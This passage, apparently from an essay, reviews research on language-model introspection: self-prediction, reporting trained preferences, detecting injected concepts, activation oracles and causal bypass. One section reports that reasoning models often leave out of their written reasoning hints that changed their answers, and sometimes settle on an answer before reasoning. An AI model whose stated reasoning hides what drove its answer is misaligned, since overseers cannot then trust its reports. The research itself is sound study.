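Lindsey adds two stricter conditions. The state must influence the description through the model's internal processing, not through words the model has already written. The model must also register that it is in the state before putting it into words. Suppose an experimenter stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. It may begin with the usual "I am thinking about" and complete the sentence with "love" without having registered the state. Lindsey's experiments give only indirect evidence that models meet this last condition.

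### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. A typical question asked the model for the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the right answer was "u". They trained each model on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour, trained a second model on the same facts about the first, and tested both on new sets of questions.

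| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

More examples did not close the gap. The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without telling it about the change. On new questions where its answers had changed, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. Its predictions therefore seem to draw on something in the model as well as on the examples it had seen.

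The advantage was limited to simple questions. Asked to predict whether Llama would give in to a follow-up such as "Are you sure?", Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. Models also failed to predict features of long answers, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model works out its answer internally and then extracts the requested letter, which would be hard with a whole story.

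If so, the model has access to what it would do, but not to why it would do it. The cleaning robot could predict its next turn perfectly by running its choice rule and still have no information about what made the rule favour left.

### Describing preferences learned in training

A disposition explanation has to identify what drives a choice. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) credits Betley and colleagues with a key step towards this. Earlier in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them further on a narrow set of examples) to make either risky or cautious choices. The examples never described the model as risk-seeking or risk-averse, but the models could describe their new tendencies fairly accurately. According to *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), later work found that a single direction in the activations, specific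 to the tendency, can capture this ability.

Plunkett and colleagues tested much more detailed descriptions. They invented 100 characters, each with a different kind of choice to make, such as Macbeth buying a flat. Every choice involved five features, and each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each feature. The character chose the option with the higher score:

score = sum of (weight × feature), with each feature rescaled to a common range

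Suppose Macbeth's weights are −80 for ceiling height and 40 for natural light, with each attribute scaled from 0 to 1. If two flats differ only in these attributes, he chooses a bright flat with the lowest ceilings, which scores 40, over a dark flat with the highest ceilings, which scores −80. No one could work out from common sense that he dislikes high ceilings.

The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character without showing the models the weights. They used the models' new choices to work out which weights the models were actually using. They asked the models to state those weights in separate conversations, so that the models couldn't look back at their choices.

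| Correlation between stated and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before learning the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences from choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate self-descriptions for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The further training also improved the models' descriptions of preferences that nobody had trained into them. For comparison, the highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of in people is about 0.80. But they don't claim that the models introspect. Training a model to choose in a certain way might also train it to describe itself as choosing that way.

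Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on open models, whose workings they could examine. A model with 32 billion adjustable weights learned to choose as the characters would long before it learned to describe its choices. After 1,000 steps of training, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the characters' preferences, but its descriptions had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had trained it only on choices. Smaller models of the same family learned to choose about as well but not to describe their choices accurately.

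The 1,000-step model had a desire-like state that controlled its choices, but it could not report that state. After more of the same training it could, so a network can have such a state before it is able to report it.

Atkinson and colleagues then tested whether models use the same parts of the network to make choices and to describe them. They trained 32 pairs of models. Both models in each pair chose well, but only one described its choices accurately. In the accurate models, both tasks relied most on layer 38 of 64. In the inaccurate ones, describing relied most on layer 38, but choosing relied most on layer 49. The researchers suspect that a preference must be stored early enough for the parts that produce language to use it. In support of this, a smaller model described itself better when they trained only its early layers.

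Accurate models averaged 0.34 and inaccurate ones 0.08 on a measure of how similarly a model used its network for the two tasks. The two groups' scores overlapped, so the measure can't yet show whether a particular model's answer is grounded. An accurate model with a low score might be making up answers that happen to be right.

### Noticing a planted concept

Lindsey tested the causal link by changing the activations of Claude models. To find the activation pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations when a prompt asked about bread and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into its network, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model named the concept and reported the detection before mentioning the word, so that it could not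 have inferred the injection from its own text.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Injecting the same patterns during unrelated questions did not make it answer "yes" more often, so a general tendency to say "yes" after an injection does not explain the result. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the response was that there was no injected thought and that the ocean remained calm.

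Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on motives. Lindsey inserted "bread" into the model's answer where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. If Lindsey had injected the model's internal pattern for "bread" before the word appeared, the model tended to accept it as intended. The model's answer therefore depended on an earlier internal state and not only on the text. But an experimenter could fake that state and lead the model to claim that it had meant to say a word someone else had written.

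*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reproduced the detection of injected concepts in open models and traced how it works in one of them, Gemma-3-27B. Many features, each responding to a different kind of unusual activation, suppress a set of "gate" features that otherwise produce the answer "no". When the researchers reset the gates to their normal values during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming the concept relied on largely separate processing in later layers.

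The study also tested a model called OLMo at different stages of training. After pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, OLMo could not tell trials with an injection from trials without one. It could after training on pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. Reinforcement learning came later, so it did not create this ability. Training can also hide the ability. Removing Gemma's learned tendency to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* (2026) similarly found that signs of an injection weakened in the final layers of three open models. A model's denial that it detects anything is therefore weak evidence that it has no access to its own states.

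Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question what the models detect, because in Lindsey's design only the trials with an injection had anything odd about them. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Two open models that had passed the original test often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, the models still could not reliably tell the two cases apart. The researchers could not repeat Lindsey's injections in the Claude models.

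They conclude that nobody has yet shown that language models monitor their own states. In their view, monitoring requires a state that represents another state as such, so a rule that prints a warning whenever an activation passes a threshold would not qualify. This standard is reasonable for self-awareness but too strict for reports. The warning would count as a report because it describes a state and depends on it. The experiments show that some models can occasionally give a report in this weaker sense, though its content is usually closer to "something is unusual" than to "I wanted this".

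### Comparing the model with an outsider

Song and colleagues tested whether language models have privileged access to their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. They asked four models to write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (video game creatures), and then to judge whether their temperature was high or low. Models told to write a "crazy" sentence nearly always answered "high", and those told to write a factual one answered "low", whatever the actual setting. The models judged their own temperature no better than other models did, and no better than chance.

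*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) applied a particularly strict control to 21 open models. It measured whether a model's answers about grammar and likely words predicted its own probabilities better than a nearly identical model would. Similarity between models largely explained the apparent advantage of self-report.

Other comparisons give mixed results. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that a model trained to explain its own processing generally did better than a different model trained to explain it, even a more capable one. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers were more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations by models from other families. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that, after two models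 were trained to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own.

A model might explain its own answers better than a model from another family could, even without access to its own states, because its guesses about sensible reasons come from the same training as its answers. An identical twin might have a similar advantage over a stranger in guessing why her sister turned down a job. To show that it has privileged access to its states, a model would have to explain its answers better than a very similar model could.

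### What stated reasoning leaves out

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and the text looks like a record of their motives. Researchers test whether this record is accurate by adding hints to questions. For example, they might add a note to a quiz question saying that an expert favours C. If a model reliably answers B without the note and C with it, the note caused the change, and a complete account of the model's reasoning would mention it.

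Models often don't mention the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a study by Anthropic in which two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, acknowledged some types of hint only 25% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that models may mention a hint in their reasoning but omit it from the answer the user sees. They also acknowledged hints involving social pressure less often than hints involving broken rules. The rates depend on how researchers score the text, and two scoring methods in *Lie to Me* gave overall acknowledgment rates of 69.7% and 82.6%.

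These omissions don't show that the models were unable to mention the hint. Plunkett and colleagues point out that such studies measure what models volunteer, whereas their own experiment asked for specific information.

Written reasoning can also affect the answer, because the model continues from its own words, much as a belief-desire-intention agent acts on its stored goals. But *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites evidence from probes that models sometimes settle on an answer early and keep writing reasoning anyway. One way to test whether the reasoning affects the answer is to edit it before the model answers. For example, if deleting the sentence "the expert is usually right" leaves the answer unchanged, that sentence probably had no effect.

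### Models that describe activations

Instead of relying on the model's own account, researchers can also train a second model to take the first model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) did this in *Activation Oracles*. In one demonstration, the model under study had to get a user to guess the word "tree" without saying it, and the second model identified both the word and the goal.

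A natural language autoencoder does not need anyone to supply questions and correct answers. As *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) explains, one language model turns an activation into an English description and another turns the description back into an activation. Training makes the rebuilt activation, ĥ, as close as possible to the original, h, by minimising the squared distance between them:

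‖h − ĥ‖²

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a description can identify an activation without explaining it. For example, the description "a guessing game about plants" might be enough to rebuild the activation without revealing that the model is steering the user towards "tree".

*From Correlation to Cause* notes that the descriptions also make false claims about the text the model was reading, and that further training does not make these claims less frequent. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims with an extended version of the method, but found that long training can make the descriptions worse at some auditing tasks. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns of a different weakness in activation oracles, which may reconstruct the surrounding conversation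 from the activations and answer from that, as anyone who had read the conversation could.

Even a perfect description by a second model would be an observer's, because the model under study never receives it. The model under study would behave the same way if nobody ran the second model, even if engineers had made the second from a copy of the first. The second model automates the work of the engineer with a laptop. It can give the owner a true disposition explanation, but it doesn't give the model under study access to its own states.

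### Access or better guesses

In the experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, extra training raised GPT-4o's correlation from 0.54 to 0.74. The training could have given the model better access to its preferences or made it better at guessing them, and accuracy alone can't show which.

Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, studied the problem with states simple enough to check, including the activation of a single unit. They trained models to report how active a given unit had been at a given word, and the reports became very accurate. They then replaced the activation with an arbitrary value and asked again. For units in late layers, the reports mostly did not reflect the change, because the models had learned to infer from the text what the activation would normally be. The paper calls this "causal bypass". The cleaning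 robot would do the same if it learned to report every Monday that the kitchen was the dirtiest room, based on the fact that big Sunday dinners usually made it so. The report would match its estimate most weeks, but it would not change if an engineer lowered the estimate.

Tang and colleagues largely fixed this by also changing the activation during training and teaching the model to report the new value. The reports then followed both natural and inserted values, and they held up better on unfamiliar text, such as Bengali. Training can therefore give a model access to its own activations, but here that access did not extend to units or layers outside the training, and the activation of one unit is not much like a motive.

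*Introspective Coupling* (2026) offers less direct evidence about explanations of behaviour. Its models learned from fixed examples of explanations while their behaviour drifted, and their explanations came to fit their current behaviour better than their original behaviour. In one model, this happened when at least 70% of the training explanations agreed with its current behaviour, but not at 60%. A model that had only memorised the examples would not show this pattern, but one that was good at guessing might.

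A more decisive test of whether a model can report a motive would change the preference itself. If a model prefers high ceilings and says so, researchers could alter only the activations that produce this preference, keep the prompt the same, and ask the model both to make a choice and to describe its preference.

| Choice | Description | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes to match | The description depends on the preference |
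| Changes | Stays the same | The model is guessing or repeating something it learned |
| Stays the same | Changes | The researchers altered something that affects only the description |

They would also have to check that the change had not only made the model talk more about ceilings, for instance by confirming that its answers about natural light stayed the same. In a related experiment, Atkinson and colleagues switched on only the parts of a network that mattered most for choosing and measured how much of its ability to describe came back, then did the reverse. Accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than inaccurate ones to recover the same share.

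### Systems without language

The results count against a general version of premise 5, in which a learned system can access its own states only if an engineer builds in that access. Nobody trained the 32-billion-weight model to describe its preferences, but it came to do so, apparently using some of the same processing that made its choices.

But that model already had a general ability to put information into words. A plain Q-learning robot lacks this ability, and more trips to the kitchen would make its stored values more accurate without giving it a new way to use them. A printout of those values is a report, but it fails the test of privileged self-access because an engineer could read the table just as easily.

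Nobody knows in advance which of a language model's activations hold a preference, or whether the model's words depend on them. Language models' successes and failures at reporting their own states are therefore almost no evidence about a program whose estimates are explicit, such as a Bayesian optimiser that prints them.

In a genetic algorithm, a candidate such as the bit string 1100 has no changing states to report, but an evolved controller might. If the controller could send messages, and the fitness function rewarded messages that matched its internal trace of recently detected dirt, selection might produce a controller that bases its messages on the trace or one that bases them on the time of day. An engineer could tell which by changing the trace and checking whether the message changed.

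A manufacturer might instead connect a language model to the robot to answer the owner's questions. If the language model receives only a log of the robot's movements, it is an observer. If it also receives the stored values, its answer can be a report by the combined machine, but only to the extent that the answer depends on those values. For example, "It expected more reward from going forward" could be such a report, but "It wanted the kitchen clean in time for breakfast" could not if nothing in the robot represents breakfast.
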